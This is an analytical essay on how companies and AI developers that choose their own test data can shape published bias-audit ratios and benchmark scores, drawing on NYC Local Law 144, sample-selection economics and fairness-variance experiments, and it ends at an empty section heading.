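# When the audited party chooses the test distribution

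## What it means to choose the test distribution

An evaluation of an AI system measures its performance on a set of people, cases or tasks and summarizes the result as a number, such as an accuracy, a rate of harmful answers, or a ratio between two groups of job applicants. The mix of people, cases or tasks in the evaluation is the test distribution, and the mix the system encounters in use is the deployment distribution. The audited party, which is the company or employer whose system is being evaluated, often chooses some or all of the test distribution, so the number it publishes depends on that choice as well as on the system.

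Much of the evidence on how this works comes from hiring audits and AI developers' own tests. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. It requires no particular action on the results, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. AI developers test their own models, and Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before releasing one. Developers vary considerably in how much they disclose, at least for the chemical and biological tests compared in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*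 (2025).

### A score is an average over a mix

Write R(Q) for the expected score when cases come from the test distribution Q. If cases fall into kinds, then

R(Q) = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …

where each q is the share of one kind of case in the test and each s is the system's score on that kind. The public cares about R(P), the same sum with the shares of the deployment distribution P in place of the test's.

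Take a system that is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. On an even mix it scores 77.5%. If nine cases in ten are easy, it scores 91.5%, and nobody has touched the system. The error from testing on the wrong mix is

R(Q) − R(P) = (q − p) × (95 − 60)

with q and p the shares of easy cases in the test and in use. Every ten percentage points of surplus easy cases add 3.5 points to the score. The second bracket matters as much as the first, because a system that did equally well on easy and hard cases would get the same score on any mix. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports something close to this on real benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Pruning items that closely resembled one another, so as to even out the mix, left accuracy statistically unchanged on benchmarks where models already did about equally well across subdomains. On lopsided benchmarks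 the overall score was a poorer guide to the subdomains.

The mix of test cases can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose a rival system is right on 90% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones. It beats the first system by five points on the even mix (82.5% against 77.5%) but loses by three when nine cases in ten are easy (88.5% against 91.5%). The first system scores higher whenever more than three quarters of the cases are easy.

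*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much a benchmark's mix of difficulties can distort a comparison between two models. It places each test item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and defines W as the average distance the items would have to move to turn the benchmark's mix into the mix of interest. If the gap between the models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the mix of interest by at most L × W, so a true lead larger than that cannot reverse. Ten of the 25 popular benchmarks examined were at least 0.10 from an even spread over the scale. The farthest was ScienceQA, a set of science questions, at 0.178. With L at 0.5, the gap between two models on ScienceQA could differ by up to about nine percentage points from their gap on an even spread.

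This is an upper bound, and probably a loose one for most pairs of models. It also uses the even spread as its standard, which Sun and colleagues defend only as a default when nobody has specified which mix matters. A benchmark full of easy questions is fine for a product whose users ask easy questions.

Benchmarks can also mislead by giving every subject or domain the same weight, as many do, however often users encounter it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyzes this problem in a simplified mathematical model, where a system's knowledge has gaps of different widths and its errors are worst in the widest ones. Users land in wide gaps more often than in narrow ones because wide gaps take up more space. A benchmark that samples each gap once doesn't account for this, and under the model's baseline assumptions, the error variance users encounter is on average twice what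 the benchmark indicates. The paper proposes reweighting each domain's score by its share of real usage, which is the formula above with p in place of q.

When harms are rare, a test can find none even if they are common in deployment. Suppose a model produces no harmful answer to 520 test prompts. If the prompts are independent draws from Q, Kaur calculates, the harm rate on Q is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The result implies nothing about the rate on P without some assumption that connects the two distributions, because the model could fail on only one kind of request, which could be almost absent from the test but make up almost all of deployment. No real case is likely to be that extreme, but an evaluator who wants to rule out milder versions needs evidence about P, which more prompts from Q don't provide.

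### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Hiring audits compare two averages, each taken over a group of people. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom a tool advances. For tools that only give scores, Local Law 144 instead uses the scoring rate, the share of the group who score above the sample's median. The impact ratio is a group's selection or scoring rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the published New York audits, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

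Under the four-fifths rule in the federal guidelines on employee selection (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 1978), a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical.

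The rule's official standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from its regulations, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Local Law 144 requires the ratios regardless and sets no threshold for them, so 0.8 serves here only as a familiar reference point.

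An impact ratio can change a great deal even when the tool treats nobody differently. In the table below, a tool screens applicants for two jobs. It selects 60% of men and 60% of women for Job X, and 20% of each for Job Y.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Job Y | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 1.0 |
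| Both jobs together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.6 |

The combined ratio is well below four-fifths because most of the men applied for the easy job and most of the women for the hard one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The same averaging formula applies here, except that each group has its own mix of jobs applied for.

Pooling can also hide a disparity. Suppose job X selects 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, and job Y selects 20% of men and 15% of women. The women's ratio is 0.75 in both jobs. If 100 men and 300 women apply for X, and 300 men and 100 women apply for Y, the two jobs together select 30% of the men and 37.5% of the women. The men's ratio is then 0.8, and an audit of the pooled figures would find no group below the 0.8 threshold.

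The job-by-job figure may not always be the right one. In the table's example, if the employer's own recruiting steered women toward job Y, then the ratio of 0.6 reflects a real difference in who gets hired that the two ratios of 1.0 don't show. The federal guidelines start from the total selection process for a single job, but New York City accepts an audit of data from several employers filling different types of position.

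### What the audited party may get to choose

An audited party, alone or with its auditor, may hold any of these choices:

- The population, meaning whose records or which kinds of case go into the test. In a bias audit this is the reference population. New York lets auditors leave out of the calculations any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
- The period. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 with their 2024 successors, some of the later ones appeared to cover the same months as before, while others used newer data, in some cases with older data mixed in.
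- Whether to pool jobs, employers or years, with the effects shown above.
- The cut-off score above which a candidate moves forward. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off at the men's average gives women an impact ratio of 0.84. A cut-off one standard deviation higher gives 0.73.
- The comparison group, which may be a group of people, a rival product or an unaided human. Even a written definition leaves some room: New York auditors have differed over which groups are eligible, and some published ratios exceed 1, which can't happen if the group with the highest rate is the denominator.
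- The benchmark, for developers who can pick from dozens.
- The test setup: the prompts, tools, number of tries and computing budget that a model gets. Kaur points out that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone. A different elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling method changes the number and leaves the model as it was. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) accordingly has evaluators explain how their choice of model, setup and scope could affect scores and rankings.
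- Which results to publish. Developers can report the benchmarks on which a model does well and keep quiet about the others, a practice that *GardenBench* (2026) describes as common.

If each of five such choices has two options, there are 32 possible evaluations of the same system, and a reader normally sees only one of them.

### Deliberate selection, convenience and disagreement

Some selection is deliberate. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Researchers have coined the term "discrimination-hacking" for picking the data or model that gives the more flattering figures in a hiring audit. The term is modeled on p-hacking, in which a scientist tries analyses until one is statistically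 significant.

Much selection probably has a more ordinary cause. An employer may have asked applicants for their race and sex only since last spring, and New York does not let auditors fill the gap with inferred data. Or the company may be small and have too little data to analyze. When the figures suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the federal guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. An employer who widens the data for that reason is following the guidelines, but the resulting spreadsheet may be identical to one from an employer who wanted to dilute a bad year.

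People disagree in good faith about what a test should represent. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the deployment distribution as part of the claim. In its example of automated driving, a test under particular road, weather and traffic conditions supports a conclusion about those conditions, and a broader conclusion needs more evidence. This determines how to word a claim, but not which conditions matter most. Kaur compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts within each set were far more similar to one another (about 0.18 on a standard text-similarity measure) than to the queries (0.057). The designers were interested in attackers, so although the prompts could be called unrepresentative of ordinary use, they may well resemble real attacks, for which Kaur knows of no large public collection. Someone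 worried about ordinary users and someone worried about terrorists would want different test distributions, and both choices would be legitimate.

Suppose an employer reports an impact ratio of 0.85 from twelve months of data. It may have tried several periods and kept the one with the best result. It may have usable records for only those twelve months. Or it may believe that older records describe a version of the tool it no longer uses. The published number would be the same in each case. Under city guidance, an audit should explain any limit on the data. This helps, but an employer that picked the best period would also give the second or third explanation.

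For a given test distribution, the motive for choosing it does not affect the error, R(Q) − R(P). But when Q or P is unknown, the motive should affect a reader's estimate of that error. Deliberate selection always pushes results in the audited party's favor. Honest disagreement and convenience can push them either way, though the cases that are easiest to collect may also be the easiest to get right.

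*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives some reason not to treat every favorable score as a product of selection. It describes a test for one large-scale sign that developers optimize for benchmarks or report them strategically. The test estimates models' capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks classed as targets of developers' optimization and once from ten others, and compares the estimates. The difference between them was not statistically significant evidence of either practice. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and an average across the industry can't show whether any single company did this.

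### Why the audited party is usually involved

Taking the choice away from the audited party altogether is difficult because that party tends to have material the evaluator lacks. Audits under Local Law 144 normally use historical data, which employers collect while they use the tool on real candidates. An employer may rely on an audit of pooled data only if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Auditors have complained of trouble getting the data they need. For AI models, the statistical weights needed to make a benchmark reflect real use come from usage logs held by the company that runs the service. Some test material is also hard to share safely. Example questions from a test of biological weapons knowledge could themselves be dangerous, and concern about that may be one reason developers publish so few.

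The audited party also knows things that logs don't record, such as which jobs a tool screens for, what cut-off a recruiter applies, or what a new model is meant to do when no one has used it yet. An outsider without that knowledge would be free of the conflict of interest but could still choose a Q far from P.

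## Theory: what a selected sample can still tell its reader

Readers of a published impact ratio or benchmark score can seldom tell why the audited party chose the data behind it. Readers who expect selection can still discount the result, and economists have worked out how much information remains. In some cases, the selected result is more informative than one picked at random.

### The best of ten observations

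Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, model a researcher who wants something approved, such as a new hiring tool, and an evaluator who decides whether to approve it. Its true value θ, such as the tool's improvement over the old one, is unknown. Each observation equals θ plus noise, and F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x. In the benchmark case, the evaluator sees one random observation. In the other case, the researcher privately draws k observations and shows only the highest. The highest noise term is at most x only if all k of them are, which has probability F(x)ᵏ, so selection replaces F with Fᵏ. An evaluator who knows F and k knows the new distribution exactly and can adjust the approval standard accordingly.

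Suppose θ is either 0 or 1 and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator approves any product that scores above a cut-off, and wants to approve a product of value 0 only 5% of the time.

| What the evaluator sees | Cut-off | False positives | Value of 1 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random observation | 1.645 | 5% | 26% |
| Best of 10, evaluator corrects for it | 2.57 | 5% | 45% |
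| Best of 10, evaluator unaware | 1.645 | 40% | 95% |
| Average of all 10 | 0.52 | 5% | 94% |

The second row shows, surprisingly, that selection by an interested party raises the detection rate from 26% to 45% without increasing false positives. An evaluator who saw all ten observations would do far better still, as the last row shows. The best of ten beats a single random draw because the researcher has made ten observations, and the one reported reflects some of the information in all of them.

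The gain comes from the selected observation's smaller spread. The highest of ten standard normal draws is too high by 1.54 on average, but the evaluator knows this bias and can subtract it. The corrected value has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single draw, so it is more precise.

Exponential noise, which is never negative and has a long upper tail, behaves differently. The highest of ten unit exponential draws has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a single draw. The corrected detection rate falls slightly, from 13.6% to 13.1%.

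We can also compare how many times likelier a given reading is when θ is 1 than when it is 0. For a single draw with normal noise, this ratio is about 4 at a reading of 2, 12 at a reading of 3 and 33 at a reading of 4, so very high readings are very informative. With exponential noise, the ratio is about 2.7 for every reading above 1. The informative readings are the low ones, because any reading below 1 proves that θ is 0. Selection pushes readings upward, toward the more informative ones if the noise is normal but away from them if it is exponential.

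Under the general theorem, a larger k always helps the evaluator if log(−log F) is concave, as with normal or logistic noise, and always hurts if it is convex, as with exponential noise. The dividing case is the Gumbel distribution, where the best of k draws has exactly the distribution of one draw shifted up by log k. The evaluator can subtract the shift (2.3 for ten draws) and learn as much as from a single draw. Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar result, under a somewhat stronger condition, for a researcher who shows the n highest of k observations.

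With normal noise, the corrected detection rate keeps rising with k, from 68% for the best of 100 to 86% for the best of 1,000, and approaches 100%. With exponential noise, it settles at 13.0%. But Di Tillio and colleagues also show that if the upper tail is thinner than the exponential, however slightly, the evaluator gets full information in the limit. So the result for large k depends on the far tail of the noise, which is the hardest part to estimate from data.

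Assuming the wrong shape for the noise also causes larger errors once there is selection. If an evaluator assumes normal noise and aims for 5% false positives, but the noise is exponential, shifted to have mean zero, the actual rate is 7% for one random observation with a cut-off of 1.645. It is 25% for the best of ten with a cut-off of 2.57.

### Conditions that audits break

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows k. This can be true in an exam. Candidates for French teaching posts, for example, draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer, and the examiners know there were two. A reader of an audit normally doesn't know k. The audited party may have looked at one period of data or at twelve, or a developer may have tested many private variants of a model before publishing a score for the best.

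A 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* considers an evaluator who is unsure of k. With Gumbel noise, selection is harmless when k is known, but any uncertainty about k makes the evaluator worse off. With normal noise and an equal chance that k is 1 or 2, the evaluator often still does better than with a random observation, unless they were already strongly inclined to approve. Uncertainty can also make a higher result worse news than a lower one, because a very high result suggests heavy selection. A researcher may then prefer to hold back the best result and show a less suspicious one.

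When an evaluator can't tell which researchers selected their results, discounting every result is sensible, but it penalizes those who didn't select. Suppose half of all researchers show one random result and half show the best of ten, with normal noise. Using the same cut-off of about 2.35 for everyone keeps false positives at 5% overall and detects a product with a value of 1 in 35% of cases, which is better than the 26% from random observations alone. But a researcher with such a product gets approval 61% of the time after selecting and only 9% of the time after not selecting.

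The number of draws may also depend on the true state. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, study a sender who pays for each draw and shows the highest to a reader who never learns how many there were. If the sender knows the true state, selection can make the best result more or less informative. It becomes less informative when a weak product can produce top readings fairly easily, because its maker then takes more draws to imitate a strong one. In the normal example, four draws can be enough, since the best of four for a product of value 0 averages 1.03, slightly above the average for an honest single draw from a product of value 1.

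Even an evaluator who doesn't suspect selection can gain from it. In the 2018 version, the noise is symmetric and the evaluator starts out indifferent between approving and rejecting. Showing the better of two observations instead of a single one leaves this unsuspecting evaluator exactly as well off, because false positives and correct approvals rise by the same amount. An evaluator who leans toward rejection can come out ahead. At the cut-off of 1.645, the better of two raises false positives from 5% to 10% and detections from 26% to 45%. If the two true values are equally likely, this makes an evaluator who considers a false positive about three times as bad as a miss better off. The best of ten makes the same evaluator worse off, because false positives reach 40%. Mild undetected selection can thus be harmless where the standard of approval is strict, but an evaluator who doesn't suspect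 selection can't tell whether it is mild.

The theorem also holds the number of observations shown fixed, comparing one selected observation with one random observation. A reader who could get all ten would want all ten. But if rules against selection would leave a researcher with too little chance of approval to bother producing evidence, the evaluator may do better by tolerating some selection. The 2018 version gives an example in which both the researcher and the evaluator gain. This argument probably matters little where a law requires the audit anyway.

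The last condition is that all k observations measure the same θ with independent noise from the same distribution. The 32 evaluations that five two-way choices can produce don't meet it. Many would use mostly the same records, so their errors would be correlated. In the extreme case of one evaluation repeated ten times, a reader who applied the cut-off of 2.57 would detect a value of 1 only 6% of the time. Others would measure different things, because results for different jobs or benchmarks differ for reasons other than chance. The error from testing on the wrong mix, R(Q) − R(P), also doesn't shrink with more data, and no textbook distribution describes it.

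Instead of reporting the maximum, a company might rerun an analysis on fresh data and publish the first result that clears some threshold, such as an impact ratio of 0.8. Statisticians call the resulting distribution truncated. Di Tillio and colleagues find that, with normal noise, truncation hurts the evaluator even though picking the maximum helps. According to the 2018 version, this is true even when the evaluator knows the threshold. If the researcher in the running example publishes the first result above 1, the corrected detection rate drops from 26% to 16%. Both practices push results upward, and a reader could easily confuse them. Where a well-known threshold exists, stopping at the first pass seems more tempting, because a result further above the threshold may bring no extra benefit.

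### Choosing the site, the subjects or the result

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, compares three ways a researcher can bias a trial. In its model, a treatment either works or doesn't at each of two sites, and the evaluator cares about the average effect across both. In selective sampling, the researcher uses private knowledge of one site's effect to decide where to run the trial. In selective assignment, the researcher knows which subjects are healthier and gives them the treatment. In selective reporting, the researcher runs a trial at each site and reports the better result.

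An evaluator who fully anticipates the manipulation, and who needs strong evidence before approving, loses from selective sampling and selective reporting but gains from selective assignment. Selective assignment helps because a treatment that works is easier to detect in a healthy subject, where it more often produces the highest possible outcome, which a useless treatment never does. Selective sampling makes a success less informative, because a good result at a site the researcher favored reveals little about the other site, but it makes a failure more informative. If the treatment fails even at the chosen site, the researcher must have had bad news about the other one, so the treatment works nowhere. This helps an evaluator who would approve on weak evidence.

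An audited party that picks its test distribution does something close to selective sampling or selective reporting, the two kinds of selection that hurt a demanding reader. Di Tillio and colleagues cite a real case of selective sampling, Hunt Allcott's study of 111 trials of an energy-saving program covering more than eight million Americans. The early trials tended to be at sites where the program worked best, and the effect declined at later sites. The huge sample did not help because it came from unrepresentative sites.

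Selective sampling can hurt the researcher as well. In one version of the model, every combination of effects is equally likely, and the evaluator gains from approving a treatment only if its average effect exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1. If that threshold lies between 2/3 and 3/4, the evaluator would approve after a success at a randomly chosen site but not after a success at a site the researcher may have picked. Good treatments then go unapproved and both sides lose, which Di Tillio and colleagues call a credibility crisis. The researcher would like to promise not to peek at the effects before choosing a site, but would gain by breaking that promise if the evaluator believed it.

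These results look less favorable to selection than the 2021 theorem, partly for a technical reason. The noise in the 2017 model is a subject's health without the treatment, and it takes only two values, which violates the later theorem's condition on the shape of the noise. Di Tillio and colleagues call the 2017 model illustrative. It would be unwise to conclude from either paper that a given kind of selection helps or hurts in general.

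### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that readers' suspicion alone could force out the results they aren't shown. Suppose a company's true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company can either prove its score or say nothing. If buyers took silence to mean an average score of 50, every company above 50 would disclose. Only companies between 0 and 50 would then stay silent, so buyers would lower their guess to 25, and every company above 25 would disclose. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unraveling. The same reasoning applies to a selected sample. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a researcher who is free to show any number of observations ends up, in effect, revealing them all.

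The argument depends on several assumptions, and small departures from them can leave many scores hidden. If proving a score costs the equivalent of 10 points, companies below 20 stay silent, because a company with a score of 20 nets 10 by proving it and is assumed to have 10 if it stays silent. Even more scores stay hidden when buyers doubt that the company has one. If buyers think there is an even chance that a company never ran the test, silence is weaker evidence of a low score, and every company with a score below about 41 can hide among those that have none.

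Companies may also not know what their audience wants to hear, a problem Bond and Zeng (2018) analyze. A high score on a test of biological knowledge might attract a pharmaceutical customer but alarm a regulator, so the developer may think it safer to publish nothing. Those with the best results sometimes withhold them too. Bond and Zeng mention a finding that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while those with slightly lower ratings did, to distinguish themselves from restaurants rated lower still.

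Finally, readers have to be skeptical enough about results that are left out. In the laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Martin and Luca, 2021), players with poor scores often withheld them, and receivers overestimated the scores they weren't shown.

The weakest point for audits may be that a company can prove it ran an evaluation by producing it, but can't easily prove that it ran no others. An honest company with one result and a selective company with the best of ten would each publish a single result and give the same assurance that there were no others, so the honest company can't distinguish itself even when readers are suspicious.

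### A laboratory test with red and blue balls

All this theory assumes that the reader reasons correctly about what the other side is doing. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a paper also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested whether people do, using a simplified form of selective sampling.

A project consisted of two bins of 50 balls. Each bin was all red or all blue, with equal probability, and each red ball was worth one point. One player, the researcher, chose one bin to reveal. Another player, the evaluator, saw its color and then either approved the project, earning the value of both bins, or refused and kept a sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earned 100 points for an approval and nothing for a refusal. In the first 30 rounds the researcher chose without seeing either bin, and in the next 30 the researcher privately saw one bin before choosing.

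A researcher who has seen a red bin should reveal it, and one who has seen a blue bin should reveal the other bin. This raises the chance that the evaluator sees red from 1/2 to 3/4, and it changes how much a project showing each color is worth on average. In the first half of the experiment, when the researcher chooses blind, a project showing red is worth 75 points and one showing blue is worth 25. In the second half, when the researcher looks privately first, red is worth about 67 and blue is worth zero. An evaluator holding 70 points should therefore approve on red in the first half and refuse in the second. One holding 10 should approve even on blue in the first half, but refuse on blue in the second.

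People in the researcher's role worked this out. They followed the predicted strategy 83.9% of the time, and a third of them followed it in all 30 rounds. The evaluators did much worse. Eighteen of them faced human researchers, and another 18 faced a computer that always played the predicted strategy.

| Evaluator's situation | Best choice | Approved, human researcher | Approved, computer |
|---|---|---|---|
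| Holds 70, sees red, blind choice | Approve | 51% | 65% |
| Holds 70, sees red, private look | Refuse | 46% | 46% |
| Holds 10, sees blue, blind choice | Approve | 60% | 88% |
| Holds 10, sees blue, private look | Refuse | 43% | 37% |

Evaluators moved in the right direction in both situations when they faced human researchers, but neither change was statistically significant. They adjusted more when they faced the computer, and both changes were significant. Degan and colleagues take this as a sign that doubt about the researcher's strategy explains some of the failure, along with naivety. Even against the computer, nearly half approved on red when they should have refused.

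Naivety about selection can't be the whole explanation, because evaluators also made many mistakes when there was no selection. A purely naive evaluator holding 70 points would have approved on red every time, but with blind choices evaluators did so about half the time. The sample was small, and every session ran the blind rounds first, so the effects of practice and the private look are hard to separate.

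The mistakes affected both sides' payoffs. The researcher's private look barely changed the approval rate when the evaluator held 10 points, and raised it from 29% to 34% when the evaluator held 70. In theory it should have lowered the rate in both cases. Evaluators gained from the private look when they held 10 or 40 points, as the theory predicts. When they held 70, their expected earnings fell from 69.9 points to 68.4, although they could have had 70 by refusing every project without looking at the evidence.

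## Experiments: how far a result moves with the data chosen

The possible gain from selecting a result depends on how much the candidate results vary. Researchers can measure that variation by scoring the same systems on many test sets or under many sets of rules.

### Random splits and a second population

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) measured how much fairness scores change with the data chosen. They used records of 2,754 mortgage applications in Boston and 1,000 German credit applications. From each dataset they drew a random 80% to train four common types of model, tested the models on the other 20%, and repeated this ten times. The training software pushed each model toward giving men and women positive predictions at equal rates. The table shows the remaining gap between those rates, in percentage points.

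| Model type | Mortgages, average of ten splits | Mortgages, one chosen split | German credit, average of ten splits | German credit, one chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 | 9.22 | 0.80 |
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 | 8.92 | 6.27 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 | 8.59 | 3.59 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 | 8.13 | 5.01 |

Logistic regression is on average the least fair of the four in both datasets, but a company that reported only the split on which it did best could present it as the fairest. If a model approves 90% of the favored group, a gap of 20.08 points on the mortgage data gives an impact ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule, while a gap of 6.74 points gives 0.93, which passes. Neural networks were no steadier across splits. The one with the largest average gap on the mortgage data, 10.78 points, had a gap of 0.69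 points on its best split.

Every split changes the training data as well as the test data, so these figures also reflect differences between models. A small gap may mean that the test applicants happened to make the model look fairer than it is, or that the model really is fairer. Rough arithmetic suggests that luck in the test sample could explain much of the variation in the German data, but less of it in the mortgage data. The German test sets have only 200 people. If half are women and a model approves 70% of each sex, chance alone produces a typical gap of about 5 points. The mortgage test sets have about 550 people. With equal numbers of men and women, chance in the test sample would put the best of ten splits only 4 or 5 points below the average, but the actual difference is 13. Retraining probably explains much of the rest, in which case picking the best split is partly a way of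 picking a fairer model.

In a second experiment, Black and colleagues did keep the models fixed. They trained and tested the four types on mortgage applicants from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then ran the same models on applicants from a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69 to 30.63 points, even though its accuracy rose from 82% to 92%. The gaps of the other three also widened, and the support vector machine replaced the random forest as the fairest. The exact size of these increases is uncertain because the Suffolk test set may have had only 127 people. The accuracies reported for Suffolk fit a test set of that size or a multiple of it.

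Much larger samples showed the same pattern. Black and colleagues trained models to predict income from Californian census data, then tested them in Tennessee, where all four gaps were wider. The fairest model in California, with a gap of 3.26 points, was the second worst in Tennessee, at 11.48. The training had reduced the gap for Californians specifically, so some deterioration elsewhere is to be expected. An auditor who tests a model on the population it was trained on may therefore get a flattering result even without choosing the data for that purpose.

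### One model, 28 scores

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) varied the evaluation much more systematically. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the plausible choices at each step, run every combination and report all the results. Their models predict who has public health insurance, using US census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000.

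The fairness score is the largest difference between racial groups in either of two rates: how often the model correctly identifies people who have coverage, and how often it wrongly predicts coverage for people who lack it. A score of 0 means both rates are equal across groups, and 1 is the worst possible score.

For a finished model, Simson and colleagues varied three things:

- whether to compare the white majority with everyone else combined, or each of nine racial groups with every other;
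- whether to leave certain groups, usually the smallest, out of the test;
- which of seven populations to test on, such as everyone, only citizens, or only residents of Los Angeles.

That makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score a model without changing any of its predictions. Scoring 61,440 models in all 28 ways gave 1,720,320 scores. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and for 5.8% the scores spanned the whole scale.

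The next table shows some scores for one model, which Simson and colleagues picked because it had median sensitivity to these choices.

| People tested | Majority against everyone else | Each group separately |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Everyone except the two smallest groups | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Citizens only | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| San Francisco | 0.21 | 1.00 |

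For this model, the grouping mattered most. Combining the minority groups lowered the full-population score from 0.64 to 0.02, which would look like near-perfect fairness. The choice of city also mattered a good deal, as did removing the two smallest groups, although they make up only about 0.33% of the data. Restricting the test to citizens barely changed the score. Simson and colleagues give no overall ranking of the three evaluation choices. They do rank nine model-building choices, of which the split between training and test data and the cut-off for a positive prediction had the largest effects.

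The 94.5% figure probably exaggerates what an ordinary audit would allow. The score is a maximum over many pairs of groups, and the smallest group is about 0.01% of the data. In a group that small, one or two people can move an error rate from 0 to 1. Many of the worst scores may therefore be poor evidence of how the model treats most people. An auditor can have a sound statistical reason to drop tiny groups, and New York's 2% rule permits it. Combining all the minorities also removes this noise, but it can hide real differences between large groups. An impact ratio computed only for large groups would presumably vary less. Simson and colleagues studied a single prediction task and don't claim that the same choices would matter most elsewhere.

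*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of choice. The audited party can keep one fairness metric and change, for example, which attributes the test covers, or it can try several metrics and report the one that looks best. All 28 evaluations above use the same metric. A law that prescribes the metric, as New York's does, prevents the second kind of choice but not the first. Comparing the test sample with the full population won't always reveal the selection, because a chosen subsample can sometimes pass statistical tests of representativeness, although this is harder with larger samples.

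### Choosing the datasets

Developers of forecasting methods usually test them on a handful of public datasets, such as electricity use or tourist numbers. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues ran 13 methods on a larger collection and ranked them on every possible subset. With four datasets, the number most studies report, a developer could make 46% of the methods (six of the 13) look best by choosing the right datasets for each, and could put 77% in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Even with six, 77% of methods could still make the top three.

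Two of the methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. An evaluator free to choose five datasets could show either one as the winner, and with six could still do so for TCN. The rankings of classical statistical methods generally varied less. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, which still leaves about 60% of that risk.

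Language models seem to be harder to reorder this way. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and uses them to score 15 models. When the questions change from science to art and sports, 29.5% of the pairs of models switch order. That is an unrealistically large change of subject, and smaller changes have smaller effects. The paper also builds 1,000-question tests with four mixes of subjects, two of them copied from well-known general evaluations. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the questions in one of those two and more than half in the other. A model's average accuracy varied across the four mixes by 3.4 points in English and 5 in Korean. Some of that variation is probably common to all the models, since a mix with more easy questions raises every model's score.

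A difference of a few points can still change which model a buyer chooses. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* selects questions to suit an English-language legal chatbot, the model that came second on a generic test comes first. Choosing the test distribution is clearly right here, because the buyer has a particular use in mind.

Other recent work explains why the effect is limited. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) examines large tables of published scores, including one with 5,452 models and 57 subjects, and finds the scores so strongly related that a few benchmarks should be enough to predict most of the others. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) reports that small subsets picked systematically to preserve a ranking can often do so, though closer agreement requires larger subsets. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tests seven models on adding logging statements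 to software. The same two models lead in all six programming languages, and the order changes only below them.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, give an idea of how much predictive accuracy is lost by using a sensible short list of benchmarks. They took ten benchmarks from the list behind a well-known independent index and a much wider pool that developers had reported, and used each set to predict how models would rank on held-out benchmarks. In the stricter of two comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.80 with the ten and 0.84 with the full pool. But an independent evaluator had picked those ten, and a developer that picked the ten on which its own model scored best would presumably give readers a less accurate picture.

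Given these correlations, I expect a weak language model to stay weak on almost any broad selection of test data, but models of similar strength can swap ranks. Competing developers' flagship models are often similar in strength, so even this limited room for selection may affect the claims that get the most attention.

### The rival's setup matters more than one's own

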